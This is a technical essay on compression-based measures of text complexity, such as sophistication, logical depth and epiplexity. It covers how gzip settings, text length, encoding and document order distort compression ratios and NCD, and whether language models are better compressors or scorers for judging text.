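Nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication. Such a proof would also show that the string has high Kolmogorov complexity, and a given set of axioms allows such proofs only up to a fixed limit. Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes.

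*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) proves that the structure function is flat for every string that contains little information about the halting sequence, which lists the programs that eventually stop. Computation and chance are extremely unlikely to produce a string with much of that information, so if any model is allowed, ordinary texts would have almost no structure to measure. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models, as in the minimum description length principle, a statistical method that chooses the model with the shortest total description.

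### Effective complexity and logical depth

Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, is closely related to sophistication. It is the length of a description of an object's regularities, written as a probability distribution rather than a set. A distribution suits regularities that hold only on average, such as letter frequencies. A constant string scores low because its complete description is short. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) proves that incompressible strings also score low, because they have no regularities to describe, and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length. gzip can't compute effective complexity because its output has no separate part for the regularities.

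Charles Bennett's logical depth measures computing time instead of program length. Bennett treats the shortest program for an object as its most plausible explanation, and the program's running time as the amount of work in the object's most plausible history. The exact definition allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012), an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. Any explanation faster than d then contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

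A random string is shallow, because the program "print this string" is close to the shortest possible and runs quickly. A string of zeros is shallow for its length, though *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that it can be deep if the number of zeros is itself deep. The digits of π are deeper than either, because the short programs that print them have to do a lot of arithmetic.

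Bennett notes that copying a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth, whereas the compression ratio of the dog sentence rose steeply with the number of copies.

*Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) treats the time a compressed string takes to decompress as a practical approximation to depth. This approximation can't work well with gzip, which decompresses a file by looking up codes and copying earlier text. The time therefore depends mainly on the length of the file, and there is no long calculation to measure, even for the digits of π.

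The theoretical quantity, logical depth, is also unstable. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, construct a sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function but becomes computable when programs are allowed one more bit of excess length.

### Epiplexity

All these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing time, who would count pseudo-random output like Shalizi's as simple. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", for an observer with a time limit T. It applies to a source of data X, such as a whole dataset, and not to a single text. Among all programs P that run within the limit and assign probabilities to data, let P* be the one that minimizes

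|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E stands for the average over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to this observer.

A source that always produces the same simple string has low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy, because a short program predicts the string completely. A source of coin flips has the highest possible entropy but still has low epiplexity, because a program that assigns equal probability to every string is short. The same holds for a cryptographically secure pseudo-random generator when the observer has only a feasible amount of computing time, even though the generator and its seed are short.

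Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve. The simpler of their two estimates adds up how far the loss was above its final level at each training token. As an invented example, suppose three models each train on a million tokens and start with a loss of 10 bits per token.

| Training data | What happens to the loss | Estimated epiplexity |
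|---|---|---|
| One sentence in a loop | Falls steadily to 0 over 1,000 tokens | 5,000 bits |
| Random tokens | Stays at 10 | 0 bits |
| Prose | Averages 5 and ends at 4 | 1,000,000 bits |

Like normalized compression distance, this estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not itself a bound. A more rigorous method, which usually takes two to ten times as long, trains a second network on text sampled from the first network and counts the bits needed to describe that process. The simple estimate was typically several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

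The clearest demonstration uses cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. Models had to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models learned quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 looks chaotic, and the models made no progress on it, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The models kept improving on it, and its epiplexity was high.

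Another experiment used chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the position first. The second format had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were clearly better at the new task of judging which side had the advantage, but no better at chess puzzles. Both formats contain the same moves and positions, so gzip would compress them to nearly the same size. Gzip has no counterpart to the structure that a network stores in its weights.

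*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) has since used epiplexity as a signal for choosing and generating training data. But the structure a model can learn isn't always useful, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built one dataset full of elaborate templates irrelevant to a later task, and another with simpler templates and many more examples of the pattern the task required. A score for learned structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three training runs, but the second led to better task performance in two of them.

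Li's result is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it may seem, because the score depended almost entirely on the lowest loss a model reached, whereas epiplexity depends on how much the model had to learn to reach that loss. The result still shows that a measure that ignores the task can favour the wrong data for it.

### One wrong digit

The sentence "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066" is true, and the same sentence with 1067 is false. With DEFLATE's fixed codes, both compress to exactly the same size. Their Kolmogorov complexities differ by a few dozen bits at most, because a program that prints one needs only an extra instruction to change the last digit and print the other. Any reasonable model for one, such as "English sentences that give the year of a battle", includes the other, and a short program prints either quickly. Changing one digit in a large dataset has no noticeable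 effect on its epiplexity. None of these measures takes the actual date of the battle as an input, so none can give the true sentence a better score for being true.

A trained language model may well give the true sentence a shorter code, because "1066" is the usual year in its training text. The outcome is less obvious when true and false versions are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this case with 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing in the training data once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

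The design assumed that random errors take a lot of space to store, since a model has to memorize each one, while a consistent false rule is about as short as the true rule. If training favours short descriptions, models should favour correct answers over random errors but not over consistent ones.

Researchers usually test for such a preference by comparing the probabilities of the correct answer and one wrong answer. Krestnikov found that this comparison is biased. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are right and that ten errors are equally likely. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each error 5 percent, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. The revised measure divides the correct answer's probability by the combined probability of the correct answer and all the errors the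 generator could have produced. A model with no preference scores 50 percent.

| Model size | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Random errors: correct answer's share | Consistent errors: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

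Only the largest of these models preferred correct answers to random errors, and by much less than the pairwise test suggested. The low shares for the smaller models don't show a preference for errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training. On a second set of problems, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred correct answers, and with random errors this preference was still present at 3 billion parameters.

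Models of every size in the main experiments showed no such preference for correct answers when the errors were consistent. Where the correct answers' share was slightly below 50 percent, the cause was mostly that the false solutions were a little shorter. The exception was a different kind of rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Against this rule, the correct answers' share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

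The first version of the paper argued that the preference for the correct answer grows with the length of the false system's description. Its main evidence was that the correct answer won 47 percent of pairs when there was one false rule and 79 percent when there were two. On the revised measure, the correct answer's share was 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 percent with two. The apparent jump came from dividing the same probability between two wrong answers. In a further experiment at 86 million parameters, a false rule with up to 64 stored constants did no worse than one with four. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

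The gzip figures had seemed to support the original claim. Krestnikov compressed the correct and incorrect solutions separately. With random errors, the compression ratios were 6.15 for correct solutions and 6.10 for incorrect ones. With a single consistent rule, they were nearly equal, at 6.04 and 6.03. With ten false rules, the gap was wider, at 5.97 and 5.71. Across nine conditions, the correct answer tended to win more pairs when the gap was wider (a rank correlation of 0.67, just short of statistical significance).

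Four of those nine conditions, however, differed mainly in the number of false rules. Adding rules makes the wrong solutions more varied, so gzip compresses them less well. It also divides the probability of a wrong answer among more alternatives, so the correct answer wins more pairs. The gzip gap and the share of pairs won therefore rise together without either causing the other. The widest gap, 27.0 against 19.4, came from a corpus about a synthetic world, where the correct answer won only 57.7 percent of pairs. When Krestnikov compared the gzip gap with the revised measure for one to ten rules, the correlation was −0.90, although five data points are too few to establish that it is negative.

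## How the compressor and the text's length change the reading

Compressed size can mislead even someone who only wants to know how repetitive a text is. The same words can give very different compression ratios depending on the text's length, the compressor, the character encoding, and the documents compressed with it.

### Short texts

Deutsch's gzip format (IETF, 1996) puts a wrapper around the DEFLATE data. According to Forensics Wiki, the wrapper includes a fixed ten-byte header and an eight-byte footer. Gzip adds these 18 bytes however short the text is.

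A 60-byte reply with no repeated strings compresses to 62 bytes with DEFLATE's fixed codes. The gzip header and footer add 18 bytes, which is more than a fifth of the resulting 80-byte file but less than 1 percent of a 2,000-byte gzip file. The zlib format adds only 6 bytes to the same DEFLATE data. The table compares the ratios for this reply with those for a 60-byte loop, "No. " written fifteen times.

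| | Extra bytes | Ratio, ordinary reply | Ratio, loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFLATE data alone | 0 | 0.97 | 7.5 |
| zlib format | 6 | 0.88 | 4.3 |
| gzip file | 18 | 0.75 | 2.3 |

With Whisper's threshold of 2.4, a detector would catch this loop in the zlib format but miss it in a gzip file. The gzip program on macOS also stores the file's name by default, so an empty file called "hello" becomes 26 bytes (blog.8-p.info, 2020). A name such as "response_0001.txt" adds 18 bytes, as many as the header and footer together.

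The extra bytes in a gzip file also make short texts look more alike. In the normalized compression distance (NCD), they cancel out of the numerator but remain in the denominator. The sentences "The dog barked all night." and "A hound yelps until dawn." share no three-character string, and their NCD is 0.93 when only the DEFLATE data is counted. With whole gzip files, it falls to (70 − 45)/45, or 0.56.

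A compressor also starts each file with an empty window, so early text takes more bytes, and any codes built to suit the text add to the file. Shalizi's digits all came from one generator, yet their ratio was only 4.1 for 1,000 characters, compared with 6.3 for a million. The 1,000-character file was about 84 bytes larger than the long-run rate implies, and the header and footer account for only 18 of those bytes. For the same reason, a long answer usually has a higher ratio than a short answer in the same style.

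One remedy is to give the compressor something to copy from. Hurwitz and colleagues describe how zstandard, a newer relative of gzip, can build a dictionary from sample texts and load it before compressing. This avoids much of the poor compression at the start of a text, but the compressed size then depends on the samples too.

### Long texts

DEFLATE, the algorithm gzip uses, can copy only from the previous 32,768 bytes. If a model writes a 30,000-byte passage and immediately repeats it, gzip can encode the second copy as about 117 matches, which take a few hundred bytes. If the passage is 40,000 bytes long, each part of the second copy comes 40,000 bytes after the original, which is too far back for DEFLATE to copy. For ordinary English, the second copy then takes roughly 14,000 bytes, as much as the first.

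The same limit applies to a file of many short replies. If each reply has 2,000 bytes, gzip can match a phrase only to about the previous sixteen replies. A phrase that occurs in every reply still compresses well, but gzip treats one that occurs only in every twentieth reply as new each time.

bzip2 compresses text in separate blocks of up to 900 KB, so it can use repetition at any distance within a block but not between blocks. Before coding a block, it takes every rotation of the text, sorts the rotations alphabetically and keeps the last character of each. For "banana", the result is "nnbaaa". This groups characters that come before similar text, so they take fewer bits to encode.

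LZMA, the method behind 7-Zip, copies earlier text as DEFLATE does but can reach much further back. In *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*, Chad Black puts its maximum reach at 4 GB, though the usual default is far lower. PPMd predicts each character from the few before it rather than copying strings. It uses what followed those characters earlier in the text, and tries a shorter context when the longer one doesn't help. It has no window, but its results depend on a memory limit and on the longest context it may use. Vitányi and colleagues cite a test of 25 compressors on biological data in which PPMd was among the best performers.

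A compressor may also be built around one kind of regularity. In *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) describe a contest where one file held the output of a pseudo-random generator. General-purpose compressors left the file's size essentially unchanged. One contestant's program tried 65,536 starting values for a common generator, found the right one and reduced the whole file to 14 bytes. The method didn't work on another file, which came from a different starting value.

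A small edit usually changes the size of a gzip file by a few bytes, but the theoretical worst case is much larger. When one character changes, later matches that copied across it may have to split. *Differentially Private Compression and the Sensitivity of LZ77* (2025) proves an upper limit on this effect for a plain version of LZ77. The limit grows in proportion to W^(2/3) log n, where W is the window size and n is the number of characters in the text. For W = 32,768 and n = 1,000,000, the full formula gives about 13.5 KB.

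### Characters, scripts and markup

General-purpose compressors work on bytes rather than characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter two, a Chinese character usually three and most emoji four. The extra bytes are easy to predict. For example, every lowercase Greek letter begins with one of two bytes.

If a program prints Greek letters at random, with all 24 equally likely, each letter carries 4.6 bits of information. In an older encoding that uses one byte per letter, no lossless method can average a compression ratio above 1.7. UTF-8 uses two bytes per letter, which raises the limit to 3.5, higher than the usual ratio for English. gzip doesn't reach that limit, but its ratio is still higher in UTF-8 than in the older encoding, even though the letters are equally random. A threshold chosen on English text may therefore flag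 ordinary text in another script.

Scripts also affect distances. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters. "Sloboda" (freedom) takes seven bytes in Latin letters and fourteen in Cyrillic, and the two versions share no bytes. A Serbian text and its transliteration would therefore have an NCD close to 1. Vitányi and colleagues left the files for their language tree in UTF-8, which did little harm because all 16 languages use the Latin alphabet.

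Web formats can make characters take up even more bytes. *About the Test Data*, a page about a standard test file of Wikipedia text, shows a sample in which each Greek letter appears as a ten-character code such as "&amp;amp;#945;". The seven-letter Greek word for anarchy takes up 70 bytes there, compared with 14 in plain UTF-8. Most of the added bytes are the same in every letter, so they raise the ratio.

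Markup has a similar effect. A list of 20-character items that have no strings in common has a ratio of about 1.0 when it is stored as plain lines of text and compressed with DEFLATE's fixed codes. If a web page separates the items with `</li><li class="item">` and a line break, DEFLATE encodes each repeat of this 23-byte separator as a single 18-bit match, and the ratio rises to 1.9 even though the items are unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues accordingly call a bibliography in XML, which is full of repeated tags, a favourable case for compressors. Indentation and the spaces that align a table also raise the ratio.

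The obvious precaution is to remove such material before compression. Vitányi and colleagues did this with music files, removing titles, composers' names, instrument labels and control signals to leave little more than the notes. For model output, this means deciding whether bullet points and code indentation count as part of the text, and applying the same decision to every model.

### The order of documents

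gzip reads a file from beginning to end, so the order of the documents in it can change its compressed size. Suppose a model answers 20 prompts twice and gives the same 2,000-byte answer both times. Each answer compresses to 900 bytes, and answers to different prompts have nothing in common. If the file puts the two answers to each prompt side by side, gzip can copy the repeated answer for about 25 bytes, and the ratio for the whole file is 4.3. If all 20 answers from the first run come before all 20 from the second, each copy starts 40,000 bytes after its original. gzip can't reach that far back, and the ratio falls to 2.2.

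With only two texts, order usually matters less. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi explain that gzip and PPMZ, a relative of PPMd, adapt to the first text and then must "unlearn" its regularities when the second begins. They saw small differences between the two orders with these compressors and none with bzip2, which sorts a whole block at once. Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, tested larger files, some over 50 MB, and found differences that were again small relative to file size but varied erratically from pair to pair.

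### A text joined to itself

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi list four properties that a compressor needs if NCD is to behave like a distance. Each has to hold only up to a small error, which may grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If Z is the compressed size, the properties are:

- Z(xx) = Z(x). A text joined to itself costs almost nothing extra.
- Z(xy) ≥ Z(x). Adding text doesn't make the compressed file smaller.
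- Z(xy) = Z(yx). The order of the two texts doesn't matter.
- Z(xy) + Z(z) ≤ Z(xz) + Z(yz). If two texts each share a lot with a third, they also share something with each other.

The self-similarity test, Z(xx) = Z(x), is the most useful in practice because the NCD between any text and itself should be close to 0. A high value means that the compressor can't detect even an exact copy.

Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, measured the distance between a text and itself with gzip, bzip2 and PPMZ. They found that the result depended strongly on the size of the text relative to the compressor's window or block. By Black's account of their figures, gzip's distance stays below 0.1 within the 32 KB limit, then rises quickly past 0.9. For bzip2, a value between 0.2 and 0.3 is normal even when both copies fit into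 one block. Joining a text to itself doubles every character in bzip2's sorted output, and bzip2 has to encode the extra characters even though they are easy to predict.

Black ran into the problem while comparing descriptions of criminal cases in Ecuador's national archive, grouped by decade. The file for 1781–1790 contained 231 KB of Spanish. With zlib, its distance from itself was 0.975, and its distance from three other decades was even smaller. All the zlib distances from this decade to the rest of the century lay between 0.972 and 0.988, so they were almost useless for comparing the records. bzip2 and LZMA gave more plausible results, with nearby decades closer than distant ones, but the closest decade was the 1770s with bzip2 and the 1790s with LZMA.

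Vitányi reports the same test on the mitochondrial DNA of various species. The table puts the three sets of results together.

| Compressor | Texts within its limits (Cebrián Ramos and colleagues) | 231 KB of Spanish (Black) | Mitochondrial DNA (Vitányi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip or zlib | 0 to 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.5 to 1 |
| bzip2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.288 | Worse than PPMZ |
| LZMA | Not tested | 0.002 | Not tested |
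| PPMZ | 0 to 0.10 | Not tested | 0.002 to 0.006 |

The way gzip searches is a likelier cause of its result on DNA than the window alone. These genomes have about 18,000 letters, so at one byte per letter the second copy lies within 32 KB of the first. But gzip looks up three-letter sequences, and DNA has only 64 of them, so each one recurs about every 64 letters. The matching place in the first copy is then some 280 candidates back, and gzip at its default setting stops after 128. English has many more three-letter sequences, so the search usually reaches further back.

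Vitányi concludes that gzip is "no good" for genomics but works fine on texts such as books, for which its window is large enough. Black's result makes the claim about books hard to accept as a general rule, since 231 KB is shorter than most novels.

A safe limit for gzip is 16 KB per text, half of its 32 KB window. A passage shared by two related texts may come early in the first and late in the second, so its two occurrences can be almost two text lengths apart, whereas in an exact copy they are always one text length apart. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* therefore assumes that the window can hold two texts of the maximum length.

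Researchers don't always run the test. Ribeiro and colleagues used NCD to compare the contestants' programs, but they set each program's distance from itself to zero by definition. Measuring those distances would have shown whether the compressor, zstandard, could detect a full copy of each program.

But passing the test doesn't guarantee useful distances. Borbely ran it on files of up to 51 MB and found that bzip2 and zlib clearly failed, while PPMZ and LZMA came closer to passing. LZMA's error jumped at around 8 MB, a common default limit on how far back it can copy. Borbely then used NCD to assign 500 Android malware files to four families by comparing each file with one randomly chosen example per family, a task where random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

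| Compressor | Files of any size | Examples under 200 KB | All files under 200 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA | 59.7% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| PPMZ | 44.4% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| zlib | 33.3% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| bzip2 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% |

The bzip2 compressor was the most accurate on small files but hardly better than guessing on large ones. PPMZ did best on the self-similarity test but never came first in classification.

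Borbely also tried joining the two files in ways that brought similar material closer together. One method alternated chunks of the files, and another cut both into pieces and placed the most similar pieces side by side. With five examples per family, the better method raised zlib's accuracy from about 30 percent to 74.8 percent, so much of zlib's failure came from how the files had been joined.

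### How far the settings move a result

Hurwitz and colleagues classified news articles (AG News), Android malware (Drebin) and images of handwritten digits (MNIST). Their reference method joined two files end to end, computed NCD with gzip and gave each new item the label of its nearest training example. They then changed the compressor, the formula, the way of joining files and the rule for choosing a label.

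With the same amount of training data, the best combination beat the reference by 17.0 percentage points on news, 61.9 on digits and 1.3 on malware. Some of each gain may be luck, because each comes from the best of many combinations. The malware gain is too small to count as an improvement, since the standard errors were as high as 2.4 points.

The joining method mattered most for the digits, where changing it alone raised accuracy from 27 to 85 percent. Two handwritten sevens rarely contain the same runs of bytes, so gzip has few repeats to compress when one image follows the other. Adding the images pixel by pixel overlays similar strokes, which makes the combined image easier to compress.

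Compression effort had a smaller effect. Raising zstandard from level 3 to level 15, which makes it search more thoroughly for matches, improved accuracy in 82 of 110 combinations, by 1.6 points on average. The distance formula also tends to matter little. Hurwitz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that NCD and two common alternatives differ only in the term they divide by.

A larger change is to replace distances between pairs of files with a measurement for each class. This method joins all the training texts of a class and measures how many more bytes the compressor needs when the new text follows them. Hurwitz and colleagues found that this was often more accurate for news and malware. With the full training set, it reached 90.6 percent on news, compared with 92.7 for conventional classifiers, and 93.6 percent on malware, compared with 85.2. On digits it reached only 38.5 percent,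 compared with 96.9, so settings that work well for one kind of data can work badly for another.

These were classification tasks with known answers, so poor settings were easy to spot. A score for repetitiveness or variety has no correct value to check against, and a badly chosen window or file format still produces a plausible number. Anyone who publishes such a score needs to state the compressor and its level, the file format, the text lengths, the character encoding, any clean-up of markup and the order in which the texts were joined. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a ratio of 2.3 came from a page of ordinary English or from fifteen copies of "No. " in a gzip file.

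## Whether a language model is a better compressor for the purpose

A language model can compress text to a far smaller size than gzip can, because it can predict words that are new to the file. However, the compressed size is not a better guide to the text's quality.

### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding turns the earlier example, "blue this morning.", into bits by narrowing an interval. Suppose "blue" gets the part from 0.5 to 0.75. Each later token then multiplies the interval's width by that token's probability.

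| Token | Probability | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| "this" | 1/16 | 0.5625 to 0.578125 |
| "morning" | 1/2 | 0.5625 to 0.5703125 |
| Full stop | 1/2 | 0.56640625 to 0.5703125 |

The last interval runs from 145/256 to 146/256. In binary, 145/256 is 0.10010001, and every number that begins with those digits lies inside the interval, so the compressed text is the eight digits 10010001.

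The decoder treats these bits as the number 0.56640625 and runs the same model on the same opening words. The number falls in the part that belongs to "blue", so the decoder writes "blue", runs the model on the longer text and repeats the process until it reaches a stored length or an end marker. The encoder and decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny difference can move a boundary between two tokens and garble everything after it. To find only the compressed size, one can skip the coder and add up −log₂ p over the tokens.

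### Counting the model

An estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, K, has to include the size of the decompressor, which for a language model includes its weights. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so its upper bound on the K of a short answer is even less useful than gzip's. Without the weights, the compressed size is an upper bound only on the answer's conditional complexity given the model.

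When the weights count toward the compressed size, a language model beats gzip only on a very large collection. If gzip shrinks text to 33 percent of its size and a model with 16 GB of weights shrinks it to 8 percent, the model saves a quarter of a byte for each byte of text, so it needs 64 GB of text to offset its weights.

Compression contests apply this rule. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how far they compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, and adds the size of the decompressor to each result. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* uses the same file, limits computing more tightly, and also forbids decompressors to receive outside information. As of September 2026, Hurwitz and colleagues give about 323 MB for gzip (a compression ratio of 3.1) and about 97 MB for the leading entry, fx2-cmix-transformer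 (a ratio of 10.3). Both sizes include the program. Since the smaller result is also an upper bound on the file's K, gzip overestimates K by at least 226 MB.

A neural compressor can avoid storing large weights by learning from the file itself. The program nncp, which led Mahoney's table in March 2026 with 107 MB, trains its network as it compresses, and the decompressor repeats the same training on the text it has restored so far. This is slow. At the speeds Mahoney lists, nncp takes 2.8 days to compress the file, while gzip takes under two minutes. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain in *Waiting to Decompress* that recent papers on compression with language models leave out running times.

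### Compression as a test of the model

These contests exist because their founders regard compression as a test of intelligence. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Mahoney argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A good compressor must give "recognize speech" a higher probability than the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach", and doing this for all text would take a lot of knowledge. A record on one fixed file is weaker evidence of intelligence. In *The Hutter Prize* (2026), Fraser suspects that recent entries overfit the Wikipedia file, and asks whether they learn syntax and meaning or only formatting.

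In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and they describe the relation as linear. But a model that saw the test text in training can compress it well without being more capable. To avoid this problem, Tan, Li and Shen collect newly published text for each round of testing in *Uncheatable Eval* (2026).

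Their July 2026 round used 7,000 samples from 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and source code. They cut each sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and ran 80 base models on the result. A base model has only learned to predict text, without further training to follow instructions. For a document of n bytes, the compression ratio is

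ratio = 8n / B, where B = −Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

The formula uses bytes because dividing by tokens would make models with different tokenizers hard to compare. A 1,000-byte document with a code length of 500 bits has a ratio of 16. The score leaves out model size, which is reasonable here because the aim is to compare predictions, not estimate K.

Larger models compressed better, with diminishing returns. The curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to all 80 models gives a compression ratio of 11.7 at 1 billion parameters and 15.3 at 30 billion, and levels off at 18.8. Models with higher ratios on scientific papers and code also did better on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The rank correlation was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.94. Size probably explains some of this correlation, since larger models tend to do better at both.

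Tan and colleagues also compared each model's performance on each kind of text with what its overall score predicted. Models that did better than predicted on code also did better than predicted on scientific papers, but this had almost no connection with how they did on news. The overall score therefore combines at least two partly separate abilities.

Fresh text reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't eliminate it, because a new article may repeat text from an old one and developers don't always disclose when their training data ends. The method is also of little use for evaluating chatbots, since predicting raw text doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions.

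### Scoring the text instead

*Uncheatable Eval* scores different models on the same text, so a model does well by predicting what people wrote. Someone checking outputs uses one model to score different texts, and a writer can then get a short code simply by writing something predictable.

A repetition loop lowers perplexity. Suppose a ten-token sentence takes 40 bits the first time, 10 bits the second time and 1 bit for each of the next eight copies. The sentence alone has a perplexity of 16. All ten copies take 58 bits for 100 tokens, so their perplexity is about 1.5. A filter that uses low perplexity as a sign of good writing will therefore rank the loop above the single sentence.

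The filter could instead treat very low perplexity as a sign of a loop. It would catch this loop, but it would also flag a famous prayer or a standard software licence that appeared many times in the scoring model's training data. gzip is the better tool for this job because it compresses such a text well only if the text repeats itself.

High perplexity is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model reads "On Sunday, snow fell in the" and gives "Alps" a probability of 1/64 and "Sahara" a probability of 1/16,384. If the snow fell in the Sahara, the true report takes 8 more bits to encode than a false report of snow in the Alps. The true report has a longer code because snow in the Sahara is unusual, which is also why it is worth reporting.

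The kind of text matters too. The table gives ratios for five of the models that Tan and colleagues tested.

| Scoring model | Fiction | News | English encyclopedia | Non-English encyclopedia | Mathematics papers | C++ code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.9 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10.3 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 30.0 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.2 | 24.4 |
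| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.8 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 21.5 |

Every model compresses C++ at least twice as far as fiction, but this is little evidence that the code is better written. Which texts are more predictable also depends on the model. Gemma compresses the non-English encyclopedia articles further than the English ones, while OLMo does the opposite. Llama 2, released in 2023, compresses the 2026 news articles slightly further than Qwen3.5-9B does, but compresses mathematics and code far less.

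In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan found that LLaMA-3.2-1B was similarly uneven. It compressed some unstructured English data less than half as well as plain English, and on average it trailed the best traditional compressor by more than three times as much on non-English text as on English. They found that traditional compressors beat the model overall, which is hard to reconcile with the compression ratio of 11.9 that Tan and colleagues report for the 3-billion-parameter version on non-English encyclopedia articles. The size of the deficit probably depends on the data and on how the researchers measured compression.

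If a model generates text by sampling from its unaltered probabilities, no other scorer can give that text a shorter average code than the model itself can, because any mismatch between their probabilities adds to the code length. Comparing two chatbots with one of them as the scorer gives that chatbot an advantage unrelated to quality.

Length also affects the score, as it does with gzip. On scientific papers, Qwen3-8B needed about 0.14 fewer bits per byte between 16 and 32 KB into a document than between 1 and 2 KB, because it had more earlier text to predict from. For the recurrent model RWKV7-7.2B, which stores earlier text in a fixed-size memory, the drop was only 0.10 bits per byte.

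### Better compression without better distances

A better compressor might still improve comparisons between texts, since the normalized compression distance (NCD) uses compressed sizes in place of Kolmogorov complexity (K). Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, tested this by replacing gzip with RWKV, a 169-million-parameter language model. They classified 100 test texts by their nearest neighbours among 5 to 100 labelled examples per class, and repeated each test five times.

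| | AG News | 20News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, compression ratio | 1.27 | 1.69 | 1.21 |
| zstandard, compression ratio | 1.35 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| LZMA, compression ratio | 0.93 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| RWKV, compression ratio | 4.03 | 4.90 | 4.03 |
| RWKV's accuracy against the others | Higher | About the same | Lower |

RWKV had the same compression ratio on AG News and DBpedia, yet it beat gzip at classification on one and lost to it on the other. Two other small models, GPT-2 and OPT, showed the same pattern, so RWKV's recurrent design is unlikely to be the cause. LZMA made the short texts in both collections longer and still classified them about as well as gzip did.

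NCD depends on how much one text helps to compress another, and a compressor can work very well on single texts without being good at this. A language model saves space on the second text only if reading the first raises the probabilities of the tokens in the second. In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that joining two unrelated documents end to end makes it harder for the model to use what they share because the result looks unlike anything in the training data, but nobody has established that this is the reason.

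The models in the 2024 test were tiny by current standards. The survey also lists a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, subtitled *Better compression yet worse accuracy*, which used models such as Llama 3. For images, however, a neural compressor improved on traditional ones when there were few labelled examples.

### Zenil's argument about induction

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a more general reason to doubt that better compression brings a model close to K. Solomonoff induction is the ideal method of prediction in algorithmic information theory. It considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and weights each by 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so short programs count most. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the program "print successive even numbers"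 predicts 10, even if 10 has never followed that sequence.

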